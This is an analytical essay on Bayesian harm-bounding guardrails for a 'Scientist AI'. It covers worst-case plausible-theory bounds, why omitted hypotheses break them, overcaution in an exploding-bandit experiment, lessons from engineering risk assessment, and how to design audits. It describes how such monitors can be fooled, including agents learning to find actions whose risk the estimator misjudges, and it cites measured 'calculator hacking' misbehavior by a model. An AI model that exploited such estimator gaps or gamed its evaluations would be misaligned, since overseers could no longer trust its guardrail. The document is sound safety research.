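The proof tracks W = 1 / P(τ* | D_t), which grows as the true theory τ* becomes less probable given the data. When the data really come from τ*, W does not increase on average from one observation to the next. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ × P(τ*). Any theory with a weight of α or more is in the plausible set, because the running total never exceeds one. If α is below δ × P(τ*), the true theory therefore stays in the set, and the set's highest prediction is at least as high as the true theory's.

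Bengio and colleagues also show that the limit on how far the true theory's weight can fall is essentially the best possible. Suppose the true theory gives a particular first observation a 5 percent chance, a rival predicts it with certainty, and the two agree about everything afterwards. That observation occurs one time in twenty, and when it does, the true theory's weight falls to about a twentieth of its prior if that prior was small. The weight never recovers, because later evidence can't favor either theory.

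In the pump example, tampering had a prior of 5 percent. If tampering is the true explanation, keeping it in the plausible set with 95 percent confidence requires an α below 0.0025. That is manageable, but under a Scientist AI's simplicity prior, the permitted α halves with every extra bit needed to describe the true theory. A 100-bit theory has a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰ and requires an α below about 4 × 10⁻³². Nobody can check that α is small enough, because the length of the true theory isn't known in advance.

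Proposition 4.3 of the paper gives a weaker bound that doesn't require a plausible set. The bound is the largest product of weight and harm, divided by δ × P(τ*). If the third theory is true, its prior was also 2 percent, and δ is 5 percent, the bound is 0.012 / 0.001, or 12, which is useless as a limit on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Omissions under the worst-case rule

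All of these bounds require P(τ*) > 0. If the true theory is outside the class the guardrail considers, its prior is zero and the condition becomes α < 0. No positive α satisfies this, so the guarantee doesn't hold however strict the setting.

Omitting a theory can also change the guardrail's decision. If the generator omits the third theory, the maximum predicted harm falls from 0.6 to 0.005, a factor of 120, while the average falls by a factor of ten.

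| Rule | Estimate with all three theories | Estimate without the third |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0133, block | 0.0013, allow |
| Cautious theory (Proposition 3.3) | 0.6, block | 0.001, allow |
| Worst plausible theory, α = 0.01 | 0.6, block | 0.005, allow |
| Worst plausible theory, α = 0.05 | 0.005, allow | 0.005, allow |

More data won't necessarily reveal that a theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an observer who considers only two theories: that the coin favors heads, or that it favors tails by the same amount. The observer's belief swings between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other infinitely often. In general, when the observations are independent and the true theory is missing, belief concentrates on the available theories whose predictions of the observations are closest to the true theory's. Those theories may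 be badly wrong about harm, as with the tampered update that passes the vendor's tests.

The guarantee requires only that the plausible set include the true theory. If the third theory is false, leaving it out doesn't break the bound and avoids a false alarm. But that theory has a 2 percent chance of being true. In general, the probability that a worst-case guardrail allows an action whose true risk exceeds C is at most the probability that the true theory is missing from its plausible set.

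Two recent papers prove results of this form for decisions based on causal graphs, which are diagrams of what causes what. In *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026), the rule is to act only if every graph still under consideration predicts a benefit. If the benefits under each graph are known, such a rule can do harm only when the true graph is no longer under consideration. *CIVeX* (2026) applies a similar test to the actions of language agents, executing an action only if it passes under every candidate graph, and explicitly assumes that the true graph is among the candidates. Both papers warn that their guarantees limit the probability that the system acts and does harm, not the probability of harm given that it acts. For example, if that joint probability is 2 percent and the guardrail allows only 4 percent of actions, half of the actions it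 allows could be too dangerous.

The two rules also differ in which omissions matter. Under averaging, the third theory needed a weight of 1.4 percent to change the verdict. The worst-case rule ignores a theory's weight once it is plausible, so losing a theory with much less weight can be enough to change the verdict. But the worst-case rule keeps blocking as long as one plausible theory above C remains. If the third theory were split into ten variants with a weight of 0.002 each, averaging would stop blocking after the loss of any three, while a worst-case guardrail with α at 0.001 would still block after the loss of any nine.

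If α is 0.01, however, none of the ten variants is plausible, and the guardrail allows the action even though no hypothesis is missing. So the verdict can depend on how finely the generator divides its theories. I don't see a natural way to choose how finely to divide them, and an auditor would at least need to keep the fineness the same when comparing two generators.

The worst-case rule does work better when a theory is present but underweighted. Suppose the Predictor gives the third theory a weight of 0.004 when the evidence supports 0.02. The average falls to 0.0037, so the average-harm rule allows the action, but a worst-case guardrail with α at 0.001 still blocks it.

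Blocking on the worst plausible harm can also help when the record of harm is unreliable. For example, one theory might predict when a town's water becomes unsafe, and another might predict when the sensors report it as unsafe. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, so the data can't show which is right. With a small enough α, both stay in the plausible set. If tampering with the sensors counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail could block the first attempt, before false readings mislead it.

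### The exploding bandit

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms without knowing what they pay. Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a bandit that can explode. It has ten arms, and an episode lasts up to 25 steps. The agent can see each arm's ten yes-or-no features, but it can't see the list of ten zeros and ones that determines which features pay. An arm's average payout is the number of paying features it has, and individual payouts have a variance of one. Each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists is a theory, and the agent starts by giving them all equal weight.

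If a payout goes above a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, which the paper calls a death. The agent prefers arms with high payouts, so what it wants conflicts with safety, much as profit can. Before each step a guardrail removes the arms it considers too risky, and if it removes all ten, the episode ends there. The researchers compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes, at several values of C:

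| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating": uses the true theory | Near zero at small C, frequent at C = 0.1 | Generally above averaging |
| Averaging | Zero at small C, frequent at larger C | Generally below cheating |
| Proposition 3.3 | Few | Low |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Few, even at larger C | Low |
| Proposition 4.5, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes more | Similar to averaging, sometimes less |
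| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then lower as early deaths mount |

Agents still died at C = 0.1 even with perfect knowledge of the true theory, because the threshold limits the risk of each step, not the total risk over an episode. An agent that takes a 10 percent risk of death 25 times has about a 93 percent chance of dying. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was cautious, but its guarantee didn't apply because the observations weren't independent and different hidden lists can predict the same payouts.

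The researchers also checked how often the highest plausible estimate exceeded the true probability of harm, this time with an agent that picked arms at random and with no deaths or blocking. With 1,024 equally likely theories, Proposition 4.5 guarantees an overestimate at least 1 − 1,024α of the time. This bound falls below zero once α passes about 0.001, so it guarantees nothing at larger values, but the estimates there were still too high far more often than the bound required.

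For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm when α was large. The overall rate of overestimation stayed high because of the less dangerous actions. In a made-up example with 900 mild actions and 100 dangerous ones, estimates that are too high for 95 percent of the mild actions and 20 percent of the dangerous ones give an overall overestimation rate of 87.5 percent, even though the guardrail underestimates the harm of about four in five dangerous actions. One likely cause is that a large α leaves very few theories in the set. If the true theory is excluded, an action that is unusually dangerous under it will tend to look more ordinary under the theories that remain.

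The agent's list always included the true theory, so none of this tests what happens when a theory is missing from the list. The problem was also small enough to compute every posterior weight exactly. The underestimates occurred because α excluded plausible theories from a complete list.

### Overcaution

With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. At the start of an episode all 1,024 theories have the same weight, so the nth theory on the list has a ratio of 1/n. An α of 0.1 therefore keeps ten theories, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break, and the true one is among them about 1 percent of the time. To get the guarantee with 95 percent confidence, α has to be below about 0.00005, which keeps all 1,024. One of those theories says that every feature adds to the reward. Under that theory, an arm with five features has an average reward of 5, which is above the explosion limit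 of roughly 4, so the guardrail rejects nearly every arm before the agent has pulled one.

A richer class of theories makes the worst-case rule more likely to block harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One example is "The pumps fail the first time anyone installs version 9", which no record from before version 9 can contradict. Critics of Bengio's wider research plan have raised a similar theory, that any action people don't understand is harmful. Under the worst-case rule, one such theory can block a whole category of useful actions if it has enough weight to count as plausible.

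A worst-case guardrail can block an action even when allowing it has the lower expected loss. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.001 gives a 0.6 probability of harm and all the others give 0.001. The average is then 0.0016. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a needless block, allowing the action has an expected loss of about 0.16 and blocking it about 1.0. A worst-case guardrail with α at 0.0005 still blocks it. That might be right if the harm is irreversible or if nobody trusts the weights, but someone who trusts the weights and has set the losses correctly should prefer the average.

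For the open problem of limiting overcaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor that demonstrates harmless behavior, and Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, have since developed a version of that idea. (Cohen is also an author of the bandit paper.) Their agent only ever receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. An agent used to good rewards has little to gain from novelty and a lot to lose. Whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or lower, a trusted mentor takes over. Over unlimited time, the expected number of these safety handovers is at most

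L / (1 − γ) × ln(1 / w)

where γ is the agent's discount factor, a number below one that sets how much later rewards count, and w is the prior weight of the true environment. With L = 100, γ = 0.9 and w = 1/1,024, the limit is about 6,900 handovers. Halving w adds about 700 more, which is a much gentler penalty for a complicated world than having to halve α. But if w is zero, the limit is infinite, so an omission removes this guarantee as well.

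The safety half of the result depends instead on the agent's prior, which covers every environment that a computer program could simulate. For any unprecedented event with a short description, the prior therefore includes an environment in which that event leads to −L forever. If L is large enough, the agent will never be the first to cause the event, though a mentor might. A generator that samples a few hypotheses would not include a harm-predicting one for every simple kind of novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent isn't computable and that it will also avoid some harmless new actions. The required L also doubles with each extra bit in the event's description.

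*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tunes the penalty on an agent's side effects as the agent runs, instead of fixing it in advance, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations. Such guarantees are more useful for frequent, recoverable mistakes than for a single catastrophe. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies the trade-off between false blocks and misses in guardrails for agents that use tools, and notes that a guardrail may receive a statistical safety certificate by blocking everything. Ray also shows that once blocking changes what the agent proposes next, records from an agent without a guardrail may not show the real trade-off. Choosing α from old logs would face the same problem.

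### Finding the cautious theory

A guardrail that can't list every theory has to search for the worst plausible one each time an agent proposes an action. Random sampling is a poor way to do this. The average over a random sample is unbiased, although a small sample will often miss a rare danger. But the maximum over a sample can't exceed the maximum over the full set and is often lower, so with too few samples the worst-case rule tends to underestimate the maximum risk.

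Even the bandit can require many samples. It takes about 60,000 independent draws to have a 95 percent chance of sampling a theory with a weight of 0.00005 at least once. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior, and list the search as another open problem. They suggest training a network to favor cautious, plausible theories when it samples. If that network misses some of these theories, the guardrail will miss them too, and the proof no longer applies.

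### Objections to the assumptions

When the paper first came out in 2024, one of Bengio's co-authors expected readers to object that the hard part is obtaining the Bayesian oracle, the system that supplies the posterior and the harm estimates. The co-author agreed, and said this might require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Including the true theory in the plausible set doesn't help if the guardrail misestimates how much harm that theory predicts. The co-author described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", not a formal proof of safety.

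Requiring a single theory that is true of everything relevant is also a lot to ask. The paper describes a full theory as too large to work with and expresses hope for bounds that need only partial explanations. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, compares these explanations to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong before a dangerous decision. Such bounds might remove the need for a prior that includes one complete, correct model, but somebody would still have to think of the right explanation.

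Bengio argues that the approach should get safer with more computing power, because the estimates can converge to the true posterior without unlimited data. More computing power would not help with a theory that the generator cannot express. Until the estimates converge, an agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the estimator gets wrong. Bengio and colleagues leave this concern open.

In LawZero's 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues use the averaged estimate of harm rather than the estimate from the worst plausible theory, and they set the threshold conservatively to leave room for error.

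## Evidence from engineering that unlisted hazards lower risk estimates

LawZero plans to set its blocking threshold conservatively to leave room for error, but nobody seems to have measured how much room a Scientist AI would need. Engineers have faced a similar question for decades. To estimate how risky a reactor or rocket is, they list the ways it can fail, estimate the probability of each, and more or less add them up. A hazard missing from the list adds nothing to the total, so the estimate is too low unless pessimism elsewhere in the analysis makes up for it. How much this matters depends on whether people notice the gaps and allow for them.

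### Cars that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), tested whether people notice when a large part of one is missing. Their tree showed why a car might not start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

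*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that 93 college students who saw the full fault tree attributed 7.8 percent of failures to "all other problems". Two smaller groups of students saw trees with three branches removed. If they had accounted for the missing branches, they would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers repeated the test with mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. The 13 who saw the full tree attributed 6.0 percent of failures to "all other problems".

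| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had | Part of the missing share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The last column, calculated here from the published shares, corresponds to r, the share of the missing risk that a Predictor recovers without the Explainer's help. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students, but the mechanics recovered more than twice as large a share on the same tree, though the groups were small. The students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43 percent, much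 as a guardrail's remaining hypotheses gain weight when one is missing.

When people divide 100 failures among causes, their answers can't show whether they underestimate the total. A second study tested this and found that people who saw pruned trees judged a starting failure less likely overall than people who saw the full tree did. This result matters more for a guardrail. Neither study compared the answers with garage records, so "the share it should have had" means the share given by people who saw the full tree.

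### Why people allow too little for the gap

Slovic and colleagues explain the effect by availability, the habit of judging an event likely if examples come easily to mind. Causes left out of the tree don't come to mind.

But people could also produce these numbers without forgetting anything. One possible reason is ambiguity. If a vandal drains the battery, the failure fits under either "mischief" or "battery", so someone whose tree has no mischief branch may reasonably choose "battery" over "all other problems". Another is credibility, since people may trust whoever drew the tree to have listed the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these explanations by varying the credibility of the cover story and by studying separately how people think of causes and how they sort them. They found that availability was a broad problem, and that ambiguity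 made it worse when the tree's designers couldn't remove it. Credibility explained none of the effect.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argue that these explanations are incomplete. They propose that people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little. Someone who knows nothing about cars would give each of the seven branches a seventh, so three named branches and "all other problems" would together get 57 percent. On a tree without those three branches, the same person would give "all other problems" 25 percent. In their five studies, the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it. Ofir's *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people with more knowledge of the subject did better on pruned trees but still allowed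 too little for the missing branches. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication of an earlier experiment, found support for the bias but also found that it depended more on context than expected.

If Fox and Clemen are right, the full tree also distorts judgment, and some of the 46.8 percent comes from how it divides up the causes. An audit that asks people to rate a long list of separately named dangers could then push their estimates too high.

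### Reactors

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear plant starts from events such as a broken pipe and follows the further failures that could lead to core damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains that the plant's overall risk is the sum of the risks from those paths. An early official PRA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 1975 Reactor Safety Study, concluded that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. In 1978, a review committee reported that it was certain the study had understated its error bands, but could not say by how much.

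Lists of reactor accidents tend to miss operator errors and single events that disable several safety systems at once. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, the cables for separate safety systems ran close together, and one fire disabled all five emergency core cooling systems. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems and took the wrong actions. Slovic and colleagues cite both as examples of how experts overlook paths to disaster.

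The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) protects against an incomplete list of hazards mainly by not relying on the risk estimate alone. It uses probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as one input to its decisions, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), an NRC report written after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Critics had complained that PRAs put the likelihood of a major accident far below its historical frequency and had not predicted what happened at Fukushima.

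Reactor makers have predicted much lower accident rates for new designs than the world's power reactors have had. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, an article from the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, cites the physicist M. V. Ramana on two of these predictions. Areva predicted one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years of operation for each EPR reactor, and Westinghouse predicted one in about two million for the AP1000. The world's power reactors had eight core-damage accidents in a little over 15,000 reactor-years, or about one in 1,900. Another analysis of the record gives one core melt in 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1,400 to 13,500.

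This comparison is unfair to the new designs, because older reactors had the accidents. A better one uses a figure typical of operating plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year as an example, or one accident in about 26,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 15,000 reactor-years should produce 0.57 accidents on average. If accidents are independent, the chance of seeing at least as many as actually happened depends heavily on which ones count:

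| Accidents counted | Chance of at least that many at the predicted rate |
|---|---|
| All eight with core damage | About 1 in 6 million |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, once each | 2% |
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima | 11% |

If we leave out Chernobyl because its design was so different, and count Fukushima's several meltdowns as one event because one tsunami caused them, the remaining accidents could be bad luck. Reactors also seem to have become safer, as the rate of incidents and accidents fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. George Apostolakis, the NRC commissioner who started the project behind the 2016 report, thought the first complaint rested on an oversimplified analysis and the second on a misunderstanding of what PRA models do.

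The record suggests that some predictions were too low, but it doesn't show that missing hazards were the reason. An analyst could list tsunamis but underestimate the probability of a large one, and a longer list of hazards would not fix that error.

The Space Shuttle is better evidence on this point, because the estimates and the accidents concern the same vehicle. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, report that the causes listed in the Shuttle's early probabilistic risk assessment accounted for only a small fraction of the risk that later became apparent. In both fatal accidents, parts interacted in ways that analysts had underappreciated. In 1986 hot gas escaping past a seal on Challenger reached the external fuel tank, and in 2003 foam from Columbia's external tank punctured the orbiter's wing. Everett and Dezfuli add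 that the uncertainty ranges in such analyses usually cover only the numbers for listed events, so a narrow range doesn't mean the list is complete.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A very small calculated risk needs more protection from omissions than a moderate one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

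P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This has the same form as the omission formula, with the chance of a flaw in place of the missing weight m and the risk given a flaw in place of h. It also covers flaws other than omissions, such as arithmetic errors.

Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its readers think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, which brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A guardrail with a threshold of one in ten million would allow the action based on the report's figure but block it based on the corrected one.

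Making the report's figure of one in a billion even smaller would barely change the corrected total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts an Oxford talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Using 10⁻⁴⁰ instead would lower the corrected total by only a tenth of a percent.

One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that an argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven that took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed.

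Two of their historical cases resemble the faults of a theory generator. Lord Kelvin lacked a concept he needed when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

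A flaw in a risk analysis doesn't always mean that the true risk is higher than estimated. Ord and colleagues agree, but argue that when the calculated risk is tiny, almost any other value is larger. Their argument is weaker for a guardrail with a threshold of 1 or 3 percent, since an estimate just under the threshold could as easily be too high as too low. In the Brookhaven case, the corrected bound on the risk was lower than the original. The original analysis took the survival of the Earth and stars as evidence of safety, but overlooked that nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had run for five years, and their corrected bound was less than one in a trillion per year.

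The risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be, and suggest reducing the chance of a flaw instead, by adding independent arguments. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave several arguments that they would be safe, all of which would have to fail for that conclusion to fail. The black holes would decay. If they didn't, they would be dangerous only if they could quickly shed their electric charge, which current physics suggests they couldn't. Even if they were stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars shows that they would grow too slowly to matter.

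### How large a reserve to keep

If analysts can't find every hazard, they can add a reserve to the estimate. Everett and Dezfuli set its size from what people believe about the total risk. Let P_K be the probability of failure from known causes and P_T the probability of failure from any cause, judged from similar systems. If known and unknown causes are independent, the probability of failure from unknown causes is

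P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

The failure rates of launch vehicles have bottomed out at around 1 in 200, so a new design is unlikely to do better than about 1 in 500. If the known causes of failure for a new rocket come to 1 in 1,000, the reserve for unknown causes should be at least another 1 in 1,000, which brings the total to 1 in 500. Engineers can also give each subsystem its own reserve, which shows where to look for unknown faults, and reduce these reserves as the system operates without failing. The full method also takes into account how complete the analysis is likely to be, which is hard to judge.

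A guardrail could do something similar. Suppose one in 200 comparable software updates has caused harm, and the guardrail estimates the risk of a new one at 0.13 percent. The formula gives a reserve of 0.37 percentage points and a total of 0.5 percent, so a guardrail with its threshold C at 1 percent still allows the update. With C at 0.3 percent, the reserve alone exceeds the threshold. If the operators keep the reserve fixed, the guardrail will block every update of this kind, even one with no known danger.

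If comparable updates cause harm one time in 200 and nothing distinguishes one update from another, a guardrail with a 0.3 percent threshold should block them. But that rate may combine many safe updates with a few dangerous ones, so it would be better to let the reserve vary with the novelty of the action and the vendor's record. Even that may not be enough at very low thresholds. The values in Ord and colleagues' example alone use up a threshold of one in a million, so a guardrail could not allow anything until someone had good evidence for smaller values.

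Critics of the flawed-analysis argument say that it would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They do cancel if a guardrail subtracts the risk of withholding from the risk of acting, but not under LawZero's log-odds rule. In the pump example, the update raised the log-odds of harm by 3.9, so a Guardrail with α set to 3 blocked it. Suppose installing and withholding both get the same reserve, 1 percent of the weight at a predicted harm of 0.6. The risk becomes about 5.3 percent for installing and 0.7 percent for withholding. The rise in log-odds falls to about 2.1, so a reserve meant to add caution leads the Guardrail to allow the update.

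### Which lessons carry over to a theory generator

Engineers add up the risks from separate hazards because any of them can harm a plant, so leaving one out lowers the total. A guardrail's hypotheses are competing explanations of the same situation, and leaving out a reassuring one raises the estimate of harm. The engineering evidence therefore applies only to missing hypotheses that predict more harm than the others do on average.

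The fault-tree results apply most directly to the people who audit the generator. Slovic and colleagues report that removing large sections of the tree had little effect on how complete people thought it was. An auditor who shows experts the Explainer's output and asks whether anything is missing should therefore expect them to overestimate its completeness. Having the experts write their own lists before they see the Explainer's would probably work better. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which one team assesses the risk and a rival team tries to demonstrate it. Copies of the same model make a poor rival team because they are likely to miss the same things.

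Whether the Predictor shares the human bias is unknown. An imperfect network might share it even though an exact posterior would not. Researchers can test this more easily than psychologists could test people, because they can remove the same hypotheses thousands of times and measure how much of the missing risk the Predictor recovers, without earlier trials influencing later ones.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that engineers' numbers are better grounded than those available for AI only as a matter of degree, since the engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large statistical trials either. For common, minor harms, a guardrail might even have better data than the nuclear industry, because it could judge more actions in a week than there have been reactor-years. Comparing its estimates with outcomes would then show fairly quickly whether they were too low. This check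 might be impossible for sabotage of a town's water supply, because the record might contain no cases.

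## Choosing which actions and hypotheses to audit

When a harm has never happened, an auditor can't use outcomes to show that the guardrail's estimates are too low. The auditor has to look for missing hypotheses directly, one action at a time, which takes expert time and computing power. A guardrail might approve 100,000 actions in a month, and its auditor might examine 1,000 of them.

Nobody seems to have published an audit of this kind for a Scientist AI. But engineers and AI companies have ways of finding rare failures on a limited budget, and an auditor could build a procedure from them:

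1. Choose approved actions to audit, and write down the chance of selection for each.
2. For each action, search for harm-predicting hypotheses that the generator did not propose.
3. Check whether those hypotheses are plausible enough to matter.
4. Add the plausible ones and recompute the guardrail's decision.
5. Record the result, even if the decision stays the same.
6. Stop according to a rule fixed before the audit begins.

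Bengio and colleagues say that LawZero's system can return the Explainer's statements along with its answer, so an auditor could see which hypotheses the guardrail considered. Blocked actions need a smaller, separate audit, which looks for missing hypotheses that would predict the action is safe and for harm caused by blocking it.

### Stakes, reversibility and distance from the threshold

The auditor should give priority to actions where a wrongful approval would do the most harm. An update to the town's pumps deserves more attention than an update to an office printer. Irreversible actions also deserve more attention than reversible ones, partly because people can undo a reversible mistake and learn from it. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes running a Scientist AI guardrail before any consequential action, alongside independent verification. An operator who did this would already need to rank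 actions by consequence, and the auditor could reuse that ranking.

Distance from the blocking threshold, C, is a less reliable guide. When C is 1 percent, an omitted hypothesis needs the following weight to change the decision:

| Guardrail's estimate | Weight needed if the hypothesis predicts 2% harm | Weight needed if it predicts 60% harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 0.8% |
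| 0.13% | 46% | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 1.7% |

Approvals with harm estimates just under the threshold are worth checking because a small increase in the estimate would reverse them. But a very low estimate gives little protection against a missing hypothesis that predicts severe harm. Such a hypothesis needs only slightly more weight to reverse an approval with an estimate of 0.01 percent than one with an estimate of 0.13 percent.

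### How an omission hides the actions it affects

The main objection to selecting actions by distance is that it's circular, because a missing hypothesis distorts the estimate used to measure that distance. Suppose the auditor examines every approved action with an estimate above half of C. In the three-theory case, omitting the third theory lowers the estimate from 0.0133 to 0.0013, so the auditor skips the action. For a given true risk, an omission that hides more of the risk makes the action look safer.

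A similar problem occurs in active testing, which estimates a model's overall error from a few chosen test cases. A "surrogate" model that takes less compute to run predicts where the target model is likely to go wrong, and the tester samples more heavily there. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the surrogate often had low uncertainty on questions where the target's uncertainty was high. The tester rarely picks those questions, and when one is picked, its result is weighted so heavily to correct for its rarity that it dominates the estimate. A guardrail auditor who uses the guardrail's own estimates to choose tests is in a worse position, because every hypothesis the guardrail lacks is also missing from those estimates.

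The auditor could correct the guide with the results of each round of tests. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) does this with a model that predicts where an agent will fail. These corrections should help once the auditor has found a first example of an omission, but they can't help with actions that the guide never selects.

The usual approach is to reserve part of the audit budget for high-stakes actions and randomly chosen actions, whatever harm the guardrail predicts for them. Selecting high-stakes actions works only if the auditor judges the stakes without relying on the guardrail, for example by classifying actions by what they can access, such as pumps, payments or passwords, instead of by their predicted consequences. Even then, someone may class a printer update as minor because nobody remembers that the printer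 shares a network with the pumps. Only random selection doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of where the danger lies. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) similarly recommends spreading tests evenly when nobody knows where failures are and the hardest cases have not exposed any.

OpenAI has some evidence in favor of representative samples. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They then compared these rates with those after release. For misbehaviors whose rate changed by at least half, the uniform sample of conversations predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for prompts selected because they had caused trouble before.

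Random selection can't fix errors caused by the test environment. In the same work, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would commit one misbehavior, "calculator hacking", 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from the choice of conversations. A random audit of a guardrail could go wrong in the same way if the auditor replays old actions without the tools and context that the guardrail had at the time.

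### Dividing a budget of 1,000 audits

Suppose the auditor divides last month's 100,000 approvals into three groups, or strata, and samples at random from each. C is still 1 percent, and all the numbers are invented.

| Group | Approved | Audited | Actions each audit stands for | Wrongful approvals found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes or irreversible, any estimate | 3,000 | 400 | 7.5 | 8 | 60 |
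| Others with estimates above 0.5% | 2,000 | 300 | 6.7 | 15 | 100 |
| All the rest | 95,000 | 300 | 317 | 3 | 950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | | 26 | 1,110 |

The auditor found errors in 2.6 percent of audits. Applying that rate to every action would give 2,600 wrongful approvals, which is too high because the auditor sampled most heavily where errors were most common. The standard correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, counts each error as one divided by its action's chance of selection, so the auditor has to record those chances. Actions in the last group had a chance of 300 in 95,000, so each error there counts as about 317, and the corrected total is 1,110. An auditor who had skipped the last group would have reported only 160.

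The estimate of 950 is rough because it rests on only three findings, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 200 to about 2,700. It also counts only errors that this auditor's search can detect.

Adding up losses instead of errors changes which group matters most. Suppose a wrongful approval causes 20 times as much loss as a needless block if it is in the high-stakes group, and half as much as a needless block if it is in either of the other two. The estimated losses are then 1,200 for the high-stakes group, 50 for the near-threshold group and 475 for the rest. The high-stakes group has 5 percent of the errors but 70 percent of the loss.

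By a rule due to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, an estimated total is most precise when each group's number of audits is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the results within it. If the error rates in the table are right, the best split for counting errors is 917 audits for the last group, 42 for the near-threshold group and 41 for the high-stakes group. For totaling losses, it is 630 for the high-stakes group, 354 for the last group and 16 for the near-threshold group. Both splits give few audits to actions near the threshold, but those actions yield the most errors per audit, so an auditor who mainly wants examples to repair might still audit more of them.

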